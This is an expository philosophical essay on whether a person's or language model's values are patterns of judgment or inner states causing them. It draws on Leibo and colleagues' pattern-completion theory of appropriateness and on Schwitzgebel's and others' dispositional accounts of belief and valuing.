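# Are Values Patterns of Judgment, or What Explains Them?

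## The question and the terms it needs

Someone who values honesty, privacy or an old friendship holds it dear or treats it as something that matters. People often say this of each other, usually because they have watched the person judge and act in much the same way across many situations. Philosophers disagree about what a person's value is. Some hold that it is the pattern itself, the regular way the person judges, acts and feels. Others hold that it is something inside the person that normally produces the pattern. The same disagreement now arises over language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. A model can also give consistent verdicts about what is right or fitting, and people want to know whether it therefore has values.

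Marta, an invented person, has to decide six times in a month whether a false statement is appropriate. When a friend with a bad haircut asks how it looks, she thinks it is fine to say it looks lovely. She will not understate her income on her tax form. She refuses to write in a job reference that a former assistant was punctual, because he was not. She tells her sister she has to work on Saturday, when she will be preparing the sister's surprise party, and sees nothing wrong with that. In a poker game, she claims a strong hand while holding a pair of threes. When her father's doctor offers to word a report so that a worrying scan sounds clear, she says he must not do it. People who know Marta say she values honesty, and her willingness to lie about the haircut does not change their minds.

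### Verdicts and their contexts

Each of Marta's six verdicts is an appropriateness judgment, meaning a verdict, spoken or acted on, that some conduct fits or does not fit a situation. Writing the true figure on the form is enough to express one. The conduct does not need special moral weight. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) counts dress and manner of speech among the things that appropriateness governs. The judge also does not have to care about what is appropriate. Someone can know exactly what etiquette requires at a dinner and be indifferent to etiquette.

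The context of a judgment is the situation in which someone makes it, the roles of the people present, and the culture. These three dimensions come from *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), which gives examples of each. Talking loudly is welcome outdoors but rude in a cinema, a judge may do things in court that a litigant may not, and smiling at a stranger is seen as warm in one society and flirtatious in another.

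Marta's verdicts shift in the same way. If a player asks between hands how much he owes, she would never give a false sum, even though she was bluffing the same people a minute ago. She may tell her assistant over a farewell drink that he was the best she ever had, but she won't write that in his reference. Her compliment might be out of place among friends who expect blunt answers about hair. The same is true of machines. As Leibo and colleagues note, what suits a comedy-writing assistant does not suit a customer-service one. So if there is a pattern in what Marta does, it has to take context into account. The flat rule "never say anything false" doesn't fit, because she breaks it three times in a month.

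### Four things one might mean

"Marta values honesty" could be shorthand for any of these:

1. Marta has judged in a certain way on the occasions so far.
2. Marta would judge in that way in situations of certain kinds, including situations she will never meet.
3. An observer can predict Marta's verdicts from a short description.
4. Something in Marta causes her to judge as she does.

The record, the disposition, the regularity and the inner cause can occur separately, but they are easy to confuse because in ordinary cases they all occur together.

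The record is a finite list of verdicts, and it does not cover next week. Suppose that Piotr has given the same six verdicts as Marta, but was honest with the tax office only because he feared an audit. If each of them were given a form that nobody could ever check, Piotr would understate his income and Marta would not. They therefore have different dispositions despite having the same record, even if neither of them ever receives such a form.

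A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if a certain condition arises, whether or not it ever does. People usually state a disposition as a conditional. For agents, the formula in Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) is in effect that if condition C holds, the agent will (or probably will) do S. He calls the arrival of C the trigger and the doing of S the manifestation. Salt tends to dissolve in water, so even the salt in an unopened packet is soluble. Marta has never sold a car, but it may still be true that if she sold one with a failing clutch, she would tell the buyer.

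Such conditionals hold only when other things are equal. Schwitzgebel imagines a man, Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer any to a thirsty guest. His silence is no reason to say he lacks the belief. Likewise, if a man with a gun dictates Marta's tax return, people learn little about her from the false figure. We can treat the gun as an excuse, or we can write it into the condition, so that her disposition is to fill in forms truthfully when nobody is threatening her. Schwitzgebel doubts that any general rule sorts excuses from real lapses. He thinks it depends partly on how far the lapse would extend beyond the situation. Marta goes back to giving true figures once the gunman leaves. If she didn't, people would start to revise their opinion of her.

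The regularity concerns how well an observer can summarize and predict Marta's verdicts. A colleague might sum up all six by saying that she rejects a false statement when it could cause someone a loss they never agreed to risk. Nobody loses anything in the haircut and party cases, and the poker players agreed to the risk when they sat down, but the tax office, the next employer and the patient did not. This summary is shorter than the list of verdicts, and it also lets the colleague guess her verdict about the car. Yet a person could have thousands of definite dispositions that no short description covers. A description might also fit the life Marta actually leads but fail in wartime, where her dispositions differ from anything her colleague would have guessed.

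The colleague's summary might be accurate even if no single inner cause in Marta corresponds to it. Perhaps her father drilled her about official forms, her first boss drilled her about references, and a bad week in a hospital left her with firm views on doctors. Three separate habits would then produce verdicts that seem to come from one commitment. Or there may be a single state, a conviction about deceiving people who rely on what they are told, that was present before each verdict and helped cause all six. No one can determine which is true from the six verdicts alone.

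### Reducing, indicating and causing

Suppose Marta has all the tendencies one would expect of someone who values honesty. It is a strong claim to say that her valuing honesty reduces to those tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* starts from the idea that if x reduces to y, then y is more basic than x. It adds that this is not enough for reduction, since one can think a bodily state is more basic than a pain and still deny that the pain reduces to it. Reduction also requires that x not exist "over and above" y, a condition the philosopher J.J.C. Smart proposed in 1959. So if Marta's valuing honesty reduces to her tendencies, she needs nothing beyond them to value honesty.

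Reducing a thing to something else does not generally mean denying that it exists. If thoughts reduce to brain states, and the brain states are real, so are the thoughts. Likewise, a person who reduces Marta's honesty to a pattern is not saying that she has no values. By contrast, the chemists who gave up phlogiston, the substance once supposed to escape from burning things, concluded that it did not exist.

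Evidence is a weaker relation. Spots are evidence of measles, but a patient can have the spots without the disease. In *Psychological Concepts, Explication, and Ordinary Language* (1957), Hilary Putnam challenged the behaviorist view of the mind with a sentence that separates the two relations: Jones shows every symptom of anger, but possibly he isn't really angry. A behaviorist of the kind Putnam had in mind must call this "countersensical", because on that view being angry consists only in the behavior. Anyone who takes the behavior merely as a sign of anger can accept the sentence as true. The same test works for values. "Marta has every tendency that goes with valuing honesty, but possibly she doesn't value it" is a contradiction if the value reduces to the tendencies, and a sensible worry if the tendencies are only evidence.

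Causation differs again because it requires two distinct things, a cause and an effect. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's teaching page on the same debate, *The Failure of Logical Behaviorism (Putnam)*, contrasts two views of pain. For a behaviorist, "Johnny feels pain" reduces to a statement about how Johnny is disposed to behave. On the ordinary view, Johnny has those dispositions because he feels pain. These views are incompatible. If Marta's value is the whole set of her tendencies, it is not a separate thing that causes them.

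Even a perfect correlation between a person's value and her pattern of responses wouldn't settle whether the two are identical. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam compares the claim that light is electromagnetic radiation with the claim that light always accompanies it. The two claims may lead to the same predictions, but they "open and exclude different questions". If light merely accompanies the radiation, one has to ask what light is and why it accompanies the radiation. Someone who finds that Marta's honesty and her pattern of responses always occur together faces the same choice between an identity and a correlation, and the choice depends on which of the questions left open are worth asking.

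### The pattern account and the state account

Marcel Jahn and Lukas Beck state the two positions most clearly in *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (2023). On what they call the surface-account, valuing something consists in having, to a sufficient degree, the dispositions characteristic of valuing it, whereas on their layer-account it consists in having a particular mental state that represents the thing as valuable. From here on, "the pattern account" refers to the first and "the state account" to the second.

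The pattern account covers much more than verdicts. Jahn and Beck count dispositions to act, to feel and to deliberate. For Marta, these would include correcting a bill that was wrong in her favor, feeling uneasy after misleading someone, and giving weight to the fact that a plan involves deceit when she deliberates. A value's dispositional profile is the whole set of such tendencies typical of holding it. (Schwitzgebel's theory covers attitudes in general, and *A dispositional approach to attitudes* lists valuing kindness over intelligence among them.) The phrase "to a sufficient degree" matters because nobody fits a profile perfectly. Marta could lack a tendency or two and still value honesty. If she acted in all the right ways but had no feelings about honesty, one might reasonably say that she doesn't value it. Jahn and Beck add that readers who dislike the word "disposition" may speak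 of patterns in acting, thinking and feeling.

The state account is a family of views. The mental state might be like a belief, such as a belief that there is good reason to be honest, or like a desire, such as an aim the agent holds. A mental representation is commonly understood as a physical structure, usually in the brain, that has a content and on which the mind can run computations, but the state account does not depend on an exact theory of this. Defenders of the account can also accept everything the pattern theorist says about how people who value honesty behave. They regard the behavior as the normal effect of the value, and so as good evidence for it.

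A pattern theorist can also accept that something in Marta's head causes her verdicts, as presumably something does, just as something in the structure of salt makes it dissolve. The pattern theorist denies that having the value consists in having a particular state of that kind. If Marta's verdicts came from three unconnected habits but her profile was otherwise complete, she would still value honesty on the pattern account. On the state account, that would depend on whether she also had a state that represents honesty as valuable.

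Jahn and Beck illustrate the difference with a man named Barak. For years he works at his relationship with his partner, Abby, shares her ups and downs, and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. Both accounts agree that he values the relationship. The pattern theorist says so because he has these dispositions, while the state theorist infers from them that he has the inner state. Then his life goes badly, and he becomes depressed and loses nearly all of these dispositions, though he would still sincerely say that he values the relationship. On the pattern account, he no longer values it. A state theorist can say that he still does, and can cite his sincere word as evidence that the inner state survives. During the months when he has lost only some of the dispositions, the pattern account gives no clear answer, since its proponents may disagree about how much of the pattern is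 enough.

One might object that depression only masks Barak's dispositions, and that the right drug would bring them all back. Jahn and Beck reply that a disposition to give weight to Abby's needs is different from a disposition to give weight to them when not depressed, and that Barak has lost the first, which is the one that counts. They admit that which dispositions count is open to dispute. Someone who disagrees about depression can change the story so that the tendencies are missing for another reason. The argument requires only a case in which the sincere assertion remains but few of the other tendencies do.

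### Valuing a thing and its being good

Neither account bears on whether honesty is good. We can say that a miser values his hoard without agreeing that hoarding is worth anything. This holds on the state account too, because the miser's inner state represents the hoard as valuable, and that representation may be wrong.

The warning is necessary because a reader who looks for the pattern account under the word "dispositional" will soon come across the 1989 symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, *Dispositional Theories of Value*, which is mainly about what it is for something to be good or right. In his paper of the same title (put online by Cambridge University Press as a chapter in 2009), David Lewis schematically defines a value as something of the right category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to say which conditions are ideal, who "we" are and what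 the attitude of valuing is. Only the last question belongs to this report's subject. Lewis answers that valuing is desiring to desire, and this answer is separate from his definition of a value.

Michael Smith's topic in the symposium is narrower. He proposes that an act is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by the principles of reason that correspond to moral principles. One of his examples is the principle that if an agent can relieve someone's pain by acting in a certain way, acting in that way is desirable, other things being equal. Smith says in a footnote that his subject is rightness, while Lewis wants to know what it is for anything at all to be a value, and that the two theories do not compete.

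Both these theories and the pattern account use dispositions, but for different purposes. The pattern account identifies what Marta values by the dispositions she actually has, while Lewis identifies what is worth valuing by the dispositions that "we" would have in ideal conditions. On the pattern account, Marta could therefore value something that fails Lewis's test, and she could be indifferent to something that passes it. In what follows, an agent's values are the things the agent values, whether or not they are worth valuing.

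## Judgment as pattern completion, with no values put in

Explanations of what people do often start from what they want. An economist lists an imagined person's preferences, or assigns a number to how much she would like each outcome, and works out which act best satisfies those preferences. The preferences come from outside the explanation, because the economist writes them down before she acts.

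Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, try to explain the same conduct without that first step, in a theory they published in 2024 and restated in March 2026. They model a person as an actor with something like a language model in her head. She produces her next thought or act by predicting what someone like her would think or do in the present situation, much as a language model predicts text. They call this predictive pattern completion. If they are right, a model of Marta could produce all six of her verdicts even if nobody had put a value of honesty into it.

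The theory is meant to explain five facts about appropriateness. What counts as appropriate depends on context, and much of it is arbitrary. People usually follow these standards without thinking. The standards can change fast, and people maintain them by approving and disapproving of one another.

### From observation to act

At each step, the actor receives an observation and returns an act, both of which are strings of words. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a text-based computer game in which a player types a command to throw an axe and the game replies that the axe missed. The actor's world gives her no score, though designers of learning agents usually include one.

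The actor has a memory, a prediction network and a workspace. The memory, M, is a store of past episodes in words. The network, p, gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text. In the workspace the actor gathers whatever bears on the decision at hand, and she builds it afresh for every observation. If o is the observation, a the act, and z₁ to zₙ the pieces of text that come in between, the finished workspace is

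(o, z₁, z₂, …, zₙ, a)

and the actor fills it in from left to right.

A piece can come from memory. The actor turns what is already in the workspace into a query, q, and retrieves the memory that resembles it most:

zₖ = argmax S(m, q), over all m in M

Here S measures how alike two texts are, and "argmax" picks the m with the highest score. A piece can also come from prediction:

zₖ ~ p( · | φₖ(o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁))

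The function φₖ takes care of the wording. It might list the contents of the workspace and add the question "What kind of person is Alice?", and the network's answer then becomes zₖ. The sign ~ means that the answer is a random draw according to the probabilities that p gives, so the same workspace can lead to different results. The act comes about in the same way, as the answer to a last question about what Alice does next:

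a ~ p( · | φ(o, z₁, …, zₙ))

Afterwards the actor writes up the whole workspace as one text, m, and adds it to her memory, which becomes M ∪ {m}.

M does not appear in the formula for the act, so a memory can affect what Alice does now only if the actor has retrieved it into the workspace or if it has already changed the network. The formulas also have no symbol for how good an outcome is, or for Marta's attachment to honesty. S measures likeness, and p measures probability.

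### Alice, an apple and a banana

Leibo and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an actor playing Alice. Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table. The actor retrieves two memories, that Alice is hungry and that she likes to eat apples, and asks what Alice does next. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. The actor does this and stores the episode in memory, where it can affect what Alice does the next time she sees fruit.

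Small changes to the workspace change the act. Suppose the actor also retrieves a memory that a few minutes ago Alice's friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him. Now Alice probably eats the banana. A remembered rule against eating apples would have a similar, probably stronger effect. The actor would also retrieve the rule whenever apples came up, whereas Bob's request matters only this once.

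If there is a plate on the table instead of a banana, Alice does not need a memory that plates are inedible. The network has learned that from its training text, and it would hardly ever predict that she eats the plate unless the actor had retrieved a memory that this particular plate was edible. The order of questions also affects what she does. If the actor first asks how long it is until Alice's next meal, and the answer is that she has a feast in an hour, she is more likely to do nothing, even though she likes apples as much as before and the apple is still there.

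Since 2024, Leibo and colleagues have changed the actor's last question in their example from what Alice *should* do next to what she *does* next. The change makes no difference to Alice's lunch, but it would for Piotr, who is honest with the tax office only because he fears an audit. If we ask what Piotr should do with a form that nobody can check, we get an appropriateness judgment, which is likely to be that he should fill it in truthfully. If we ask what he does, and supply enough memories of what he is like, we get a forecast, which is likely to be that he understates his income. In the restated theory, the actor's conduct comes from forecasts about the person she is playing.

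### Two ways to decide

The actor can ask the network several questions before the last one, and each answer becomes part of the context for the next. Leibo and colleagues call such a sequence a decision logic. They compare two, and take the second from the organization theorists James March and Johan Olsen.

| Step | Rational procedure | Appropriateness procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What are my options? | What kind of situation is this? |
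| 2 | What would follow from each of them? | What kind of person am I? |
| 3 | Which has the highest expected value? | What does such a person do in such a situation? |

Suppose Marta is writing a job reference for her unpunctual assistant. If she follows the rational procedure, she lists what she could write and estimates how each option would affect him, the next employer and her own reputation. If she follows the appropriateness procedure, she notes that this is a job reference and that she is a former boss who is honest with people, and she writes what such a boss writes. Both procedures usually produce the same letter. They may produce different letters if the assistant is moving abroad, the new job hardly requires punctuality and nobody will ever check, because the calculation may then favor lying about his punctuality.

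Leibo and colleagues use these questions to describe how a person organizes information on the way to a decision, and do not claim that people silently recite them. They accept that some people follow the rational procedure, but think people learn it, as they learn other customs, in communities that expect it. Journals turn down economists who violate the axioms of expected utility theory, and a manager who cannot show a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. The network also predicts from the context which procedure a person uses.

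They cite research on Hadza bow makers as evidence that skilled people can do without the rational procedure. The experts in that study did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks like "it is the Hadza way". Yet hunters with these bows provide most of the meat the Hadza eat. The finding fits the theory well as an account of how the makers choose their means. We learn much less from it about their ends, since a man who copies his elders' bow in every detail presumably still wants it to kill game.

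### Why not start from preferences?

Leibo and colleagues object to preferences fixed in advance partly because the modeler has to invent them. They point out that small changes in the order of the numbers representing those preferences can change a model's results dramatically, and that the modeler has little evidence for choosing which numbers to use. In 2024 they compared reward functions to the epicycles in Ptolemy's astronomy, extra circles that kept the theory in agreement with observations of the sky.

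The other complaint is that a theory that starts from tastes cannot explain where they come from. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone who prefers 16th-century Mongolian folk music to electronic dance music. Nobody is born with that preference. When she asks herself what kind of person she is, she recalls many times she enjoyed folk music and few when she enjoyed electronic. She concludes that she is someone who likes folk music and chooses it the next time she has to choose, so her preference came from her behavior. They quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie's similar claim about morality, that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, more than the other way round. They call preferences that arise this way inside the model "endogenous".

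They also argue that the pattern theory can predict whatever a utility theory predicts, without including utility. If the workspace contains a statement that the goal of a game is to maximize some quantity r, a description of the state of play, and a request for the next move, a capable enough network will output the move that maximizes r. The pattern theory needs only this one mechanism, while the utility theory also needs a maximizer and a utility function.

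With this defense, Leibo and colleagues concede that both approaches are general enough to fit all the facts. If so, observing people's choices could never show that people lack a stored ranking of outcomes, and the argument has to rest entirely on simplicity. How simple the theory looks depends on what one counts. The modeler writes no utility function, but she uses a network that has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who wanted things. Leibo and colleagues explicitly assume that the network's choices reflect "reasonably sensible and stable preferences". In the restatement they remark that a network trained only on text from 1950 would absorb very different norms about gender and authority from one trained on text from 2025. They can reply that utility theories also need such a network, to supply common sense. That reply is fair if one is counting parts, but "no values put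 in" is then true only of what the modeler enters by hand.

Endogenous preferences also need not fit on a single scale. In one of their examples, a person is choosing a vacation. As someone who cares about her health, she prefers the beach to the mountains. As an adventurer, she prefers the mountains to a trip around foreign museums, and as an intellectual, she prefers the museums to the beach. No assignment of numbers to the three trips fits all of these choices. This is a problem for the view that people apply a single utility function to every choice, but it is consistent with saying that this person values health, adventure and learning, and that the way the choice comes up affects which of them prevails.

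### Norms in memory and norms in the weights

Leibo and colleagues call a behavior normative when, by convention, people across a large group of mostly strangers approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. In their theory, sanctions are expressions of approval or disapproval, from prison sentences to gossip, and they do not have to reward or punish anyone. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister will not hear of it, but your friend will have a memory that makes her predict different conduct from people in that office.

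Some of these norms are explicit, meaning that people can state them in standard words, as they do with laws, proverbs and the rules of a card game. The actor holds a newly learned explicit norm in memory, and it has an effect only when she retrieves it. Other norms are implicit. Most people can tell when someone is standing too close to them in conversation, but they cannot agree on a rule for the right distance. The theory places implicit norms in the network's weights, the numerical settings that determine its predictions, so they shape every prediction without anyone recalling them.

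An explicit norm can become implicit. If the actor keeps retrieving the same memory, the network gradually learns from those episodes to respond as though the memory were present. Leibo and colleagues call this consolidation, after the process by which the brain makes memories permanent. Suppose Marta's first boss told her never to put anything in a reference that she could not defend to the next employer. For her first few letters she has to remember the rule. Twenty years later, she has forgotten the rule and the conversation, but she still can't bring herself to write "punctual". In 2024, Leibo and colleagues described an imaginary "virtual lesion" that distinguishes the two stages by deleting one memory. The deletion changes what the actor does only if it happens before consolidation.

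Explicit norms are easier to disrupt than implicit ones. To apply an explicit norm, a person often needs a long chain of thought, and having to rehearse a string of digits at the same time can interrupt it. Applying an implicit norm takes only a step or two, so people can do it while distracted. Argument can also weaken an explicit norm. For example, someone who feels obliged to give money to the distant poor may reason that richer people give nothing and then feel free to keep it. Implicit norms rarely give way like this. Leibo and colleagues write, "Repetition changes implicit norms, not reflection."

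Leibo and colleagues connect this with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on moral dumbfounding. Many of Haidt's participants condemned a person who cleans a toilet, in private, with the national flag. They offered reasons and dropped each one when reminded that it did not fit the story, but they kept their verdict. Leibo and colleagues say that an implicit norm produced the verdict and that the participants looked for reasons afterwards. They expect implicit norms to override explicit ones in private, but in public the fear of punishment can make people follow the law instead. Their theory predicts Haidt's result, but one would expect the same result if the participants had a settled attachment to the flag that they were bad at describing.

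### From preferences to values

Leibo and colleagues argue that one can construct a theory of human behavior without a numerical reward or utility. Their theory lends itself to a further reading, in which Marta's valuing honesty is nothing more than her tendency to complete certain situations with honest verdicts, but they don't argue for this reduction of values to patterns of judgment. They write freely of societies whose members disagree deeply about "underlying values", and they decline to say how humans "really are", because they judge a theory by its usefulness.

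They come closest to it in what they say about preferences. In 2024 they let a context u, such as the fact that Alice is allergic to apples, induce a preference for x over y when

p(x | u, "x or y?") ≥ p(y | u, "x or y?")

so that Alice prefers whichever fruit the network is more likely to choose for her, given u. In the restatement, Leibo and colleagues gloss a preference as "the most probable pattern completion". This reads like an identity, but a preference in this sense is a small thing. Tonight, with a pair of threes, Marta would rather bluff than fold, and it does not follow that she holds deceit dear. To get from preferences to values, one would have to add what she would choose in a great many other contexts, and probably what she would feel.

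The formula at least makes clear that anyone who uses this theory to reduce values to patterns is reducing them to dispositions. The network assigns probabilities even to prompts that nobody has given it, so the pattern includes what Marta would do as well as what she has done. The theory's account of convention is also dispositional. Leibo and colleagues count an actor as sensitive to convention if editing her memories would change her conduct. For example, if every "hello" she remembered became "duck duck duck", she would start greeting people that way.

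Where values come from doesn't settle whether they are patterns of judgment or states that explain those patterns. The theory traces preferences to experience, convention and other people's approval, and one could say the same of values, allowing some room for biology. Both the pattern account and the state account can accept this. Marta's father may have drilled her into a set of honest tendencies, or into a conviction that then produced them, and either way her upbringing caused her to value honesty.

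The theory weakens one kind of evidence for the state account. In Jahn and Beck's example, Barak is depressed but sincerely says that he values his relationship, and a state theorist can cite this as evidence that he still does. According to Leibo and colleagues, people also answer questions about themselves by pattern completion. They cite patients in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. An experimenter can show the right half a reason to do something, and the left hand does it. The left half, which controls speech and was never shown the reason, then gives a different one with complete confidence. Barak has years of memories in which he cares about Abby. If he answers by completing the pattern in those memories, he isn't lying, but he would say that he values the relationship whether or not any separate state of valuing had survived.

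### Does Alice have a value after all?

"Alice likes to eat apples" is in the actor's memory before the example begins. An objector can say that this is a value, or at least a standing preference, written in plain English. It is there when no fruit is in sight, it has content, and it helps cause what Alice does, since she would have been more likely to choose the banana without it.

A defender of the reductive reading can answer that the sentence only summarizes a pattern. Alice has enjoyed many apples, the actor once asked what Alice likes, and the network's answer went into memory. If we deleted the sentence, the actor could write it again from the same episodes. The sentence may have originated this way, but once it is in memory it has effects of its own. Suppose an aunt had told Alice throughout her childhood that Alice loved apples, when Alice had hardly tasted one. The sentence would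 be false, but the actor would still reach for the apple because of it.

A better answer is that the sentence represents Alice as liking apples, which is different from representing apples as good. Her brother might have the same sentence in his memory, where it would lead to forecasts about Alice. It leads Alice to eat apples only because the actor carries out her forecasts about herself. Likewise, "I am the kind of person who tells the truth" describes Marta without representing honesty as valuable, and she could think it with regret. On the state account, at least as Jahn and Beck state it, Marta needs a state that does represent honesty as valuable, so this sentence does not qualify.

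A state theorist who thinks values are more like desires than beliefs will not be persuaded. The actor always carries out her forecasts about Alice, so in her the sentence regularly moves Alice toward apples, which is roughly what a desire for apples would do. On this view, I-statements and third-person statements are two ways of writing the same motive. That seems right for this example. Alice's taste is in the model from the start, and the theory adds an account of how it could have got there.

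The defender can instead remove the sentence and rely on the weights alone. Leibo and colleagues describe a person who became a vegetarian through years of encouragement. She may have a memory of being a vegetarian, but if the pattern has consolidated, she doesn't need it. She simply prefers vegetarian food, even when she learns that meat is on sale. Her tendency persists across contexts and resists temptation, so many people would readily call it a value.

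But the same weights also hold the information that plates are inedible, that Paris is the capital of France and that meat-eaters like a bargain. Leibo and colleagues assume for most purposes that adults who share a culture and a language have nearly the same network and differ mainly in their memories. On that assumption, Marta's network would predict a false tax return if it had Piotr's memories to work from. It contains knowledge of how both honest people and cheats behave, and it favors neither. It might favor honesty whatever memories she retrieves, but only if we drop the assumption and let the network learn from Marta's own life for long enough. Even then, p is just a function from texts to probabilities. One component that represents deceit as bad could produce it, and so could three unconnected habits about forms, references and doctors. The formulas are the same in both cases, so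 we would have to look inside an actual network to tell them apart.

The pattern theorist's best reply is to admit that memories and weights are both inner causes, but deny that either is the value. Marta's refusal to write "punctual" depended on a remembered sentence when she was new to her job, and now depends on the weights. If her value had been the sentence, she would have lost it on the day she forgot her boss's rule, although her conduct didn't change that day. It seems more natural to say that the value stayed the same while its cause moved from memory to the weights. The state theorist can answer that a conviction about honesty could also survive a change of storage, just as people still know that Paris is the capital of France after they forget where they learned it. But an actor can predict every line of an honest woman's part without caring about honesty, so this answer works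 only if the weights contain something that represents honesty as valuable, beyond whatever makes the honest completion likely.

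## The view that a value is a profile of dispositions

An actor can play an honest character without caring about honesty. If a value were only a pattern in what people say and do in public, the actor would value honesty for as long as the play lasted. The philosophers who developed the pattern account avoid this result by counting much more as part of the pattern, including what a person feels and thinks when nobody is watching.

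### Predictions or summaries

Gilbert Ryle started this tradition with *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which attacked the idea that a hidden series of mental events produces a person's conduct. When we call a glass brittle, we mean that it will probably shatter if someone hits it, not that some event is happening inside it. Ryle thought that many of the words we use to describe people work the same way, and he compared such statements to tickets because they allow us to infer one fact from another. If a buyer knows that Marta values honesty, and she tells him that the clutch is sound, he can infer that she believes it.

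Stuart Hampshire held instead, in "Dispositions" (1953), that to ascribe a trait to someone is to sum up how that person has behaved so far. The two views differ over Piotr, who has given the same six verdicts as Marta but would cheat on a tax form that nobody could check. An acquaintance who calls both of them honest is right on Hampshire's view, because she has summed up their records correctly. By Ryle's standard she is wrong about Piotr, because her description will lead people to trust him with the form.

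Schwitzgebel sides with Ryle, since the dispositions he describes cover what a person would do as well as what she has done. But he keeps something of Hampshire's thought, because his central examples are attitudes that actually show in a person's conduct and reasoning. He also suggests that love may require tendencies that someone has acted on. For example, a man who would be devoted to his wife only in circumstances that never arise probably doesn't love her.

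Schwitzgebel points out that Ryle's short discussion of belief doesn't fit well with Ryle's reputation as a behaviorist. According to Ryle, a person who believes the ice is thin skates warily and warns others, but she also shudders and imagines disasters. Hampshire had already found an "ambiguity of purpose" in Ryle's book when he reviewed it in 1950. Schwitzgebel claims Ryle as the first, if wavering, supporter of his own view, but admits that this is a bit optimistic.

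### What the profile contains

In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), Schwitzgebel holds that wanting his daughter to do well in school requires only that he have a certain set of dispositions. Some are behavioral, such as dispositions to encourage her and not to interfere with her homework. Others are phenomenal, meaning that they concern conscious experience. He is disposed to feel disappointed when she fails and to have happy fantasies about her future. The rest are cognitive, such as dispositions to make plans and to reject conflicting desires, like a desire that she drop out for a career in fashion.

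Schwitzgebel treats valuing in the same way. A woman who values her marriage, he writes, will say so if asked, but she will also willingly spend time on its tensions, accept some setbacks to her career, and feel alarm if her husband's attitude seems to change. She won't seriously consider an affair. A husband who complains that his wife doesn't value the marriage enough is complaining that she falls short of this pattern.

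Ordinary opinion settles what belongs in the profile. Schwitzgebel speaks of a stereotype, by which he means a cluster of properties that people would regard as characteristic of a thing. Having four legs is part of the stereotype of a tiger, though a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. Nobody needs to have drawn up the list in advance. Few people have ever considered what a passionate love of squids involves, but most could say at once that such a person would have pictures of squids on the wall and strong feelings about octopuses. Schwitzgebel's proposal for valuing then comes to this:

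A person values X if her dispositions match the stereotype for valuing X closely enough, and in the respects that matter.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for holding a value, and which ones matter depends on why someone is asking. In an example from Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper, a student named Ellen sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when talking about a male anarchist. We can say she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Madrid. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, but the most useful description of it changes. An employer and a friend with a new haircut could likewise give different answers about how much Marta values honesty without either being wrong.

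Schwitzgebel compares having a value to having a personality trait. Once we know that a woman enjoys parties, makes friends easily and takes the lead in company, it would be odd to ask whether she is also an extravert. He thinks it is just as odd to describe someone's whole profile and then ask whether she really has the value.

Schwitzgebel freely mentions other mental states in his list, which Ryle's more behaviorist readers would have tried to avoid. Marta will tell the buyer about the clutch only if she believes it is failing, so nobody can fully describe her honesty in terms of outward behavior alone. Schwitzgebel can accept this because he wants to say when it is right to ascribe a particular attitude to a person, and he can take the rest of her mind for granted while he does so. It would defeat his account if he wanted to replace all talk of the mind with talk of behavior.

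Schwitzgebel's most frequent example of valuing is a nineteen-year-old neighbor he calls Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck and was going to community college because he couldn't afford a four-year school. Schwitzgebel never asked him whether the truck or his education mattered more, but he asks us to suppose that Ethan generally lived as if the truck did. We could then say that Ethan values the truck over his education, that he thinks the truck is more important, or that he wants it more. Schwitzgebel thinks these three descriptions pick out largely the same dispositions with slightly different emphasis, although philosophers usually separate beliefs from desires because beliefs are supposed to fit the world and desires to change it.

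The two facts he learned about Ethan would not support any of the three. A truck may cost much less than four years of tuition, so a young man who treasured education could have bought one after giving up on the degree. All the support comes from the supposition about how Ethan lives, as it should on Schwitzgebel's account, since one purchase is a very small part of a profile.

### Mixed cases, counting and aliens

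Colm, a hypothetical math teacher, sincerely says that girls and boys are equally good at math, and he has argued for it in staff meetings. In class, though, he gives the hardest problems to boys and is a little surprised each time a girl solves one first. He tells boys who do badly to work harder, but suggests an easier course to girls who do badly. It seems wrong to say simply that Colm believes in equal ability, or that he values his students' talents equally, and just as wrong to deny either claim.

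Schwitzgebel describes a similar case, in which Juliet, a philosophy professor, sincerely holds that people of all races are equally beautiful, but at the beach she admires the white bathers most quickly and spontaneously. He says she "kind of" finds all the races equally beautiful. On his account, once we know everything about how Juliet acts, thinks and feels, no further question remains about her attitude. He argues that if an attitude were a sentence stored in the head, we would still have to ask which sentence she has stored.

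Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that people who believe in inner representations have better tools than this. One comes from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who defend such representations and distinguish failing to store a belief from failing to access it. A man who can't recall an old friend's name, but picks it out of a list, still has it stored. Antonio, who feels sure of a higher power in church but won't defend one in a debate, is better described as holding conflicting beliefs. If we say only that each man partly matches a stereotype, we miss this difference. It would matter to Colm's principal. A note on Colm's desk might be enough if he merely fails to access his egalitarian belief when the class gets noisy, but it would probably do little if he also holds a contrary belief.

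Schwitzgebel can accept all of this as an account of why people sometimes fit a profile only in part. His 2002 paper lists forgetting and self-deception separately among the ways this happens, and he expects scientists to investigate why. Moore and Botterill, for their part, concede that a person can have a representation without there being a clear answer to what he really believes, because that depends on how widely the representation influences him. So mixed cases don't refute the state account, but a state theorist who follows Moore and Botterill accepts that the pattern is part of what believing is.

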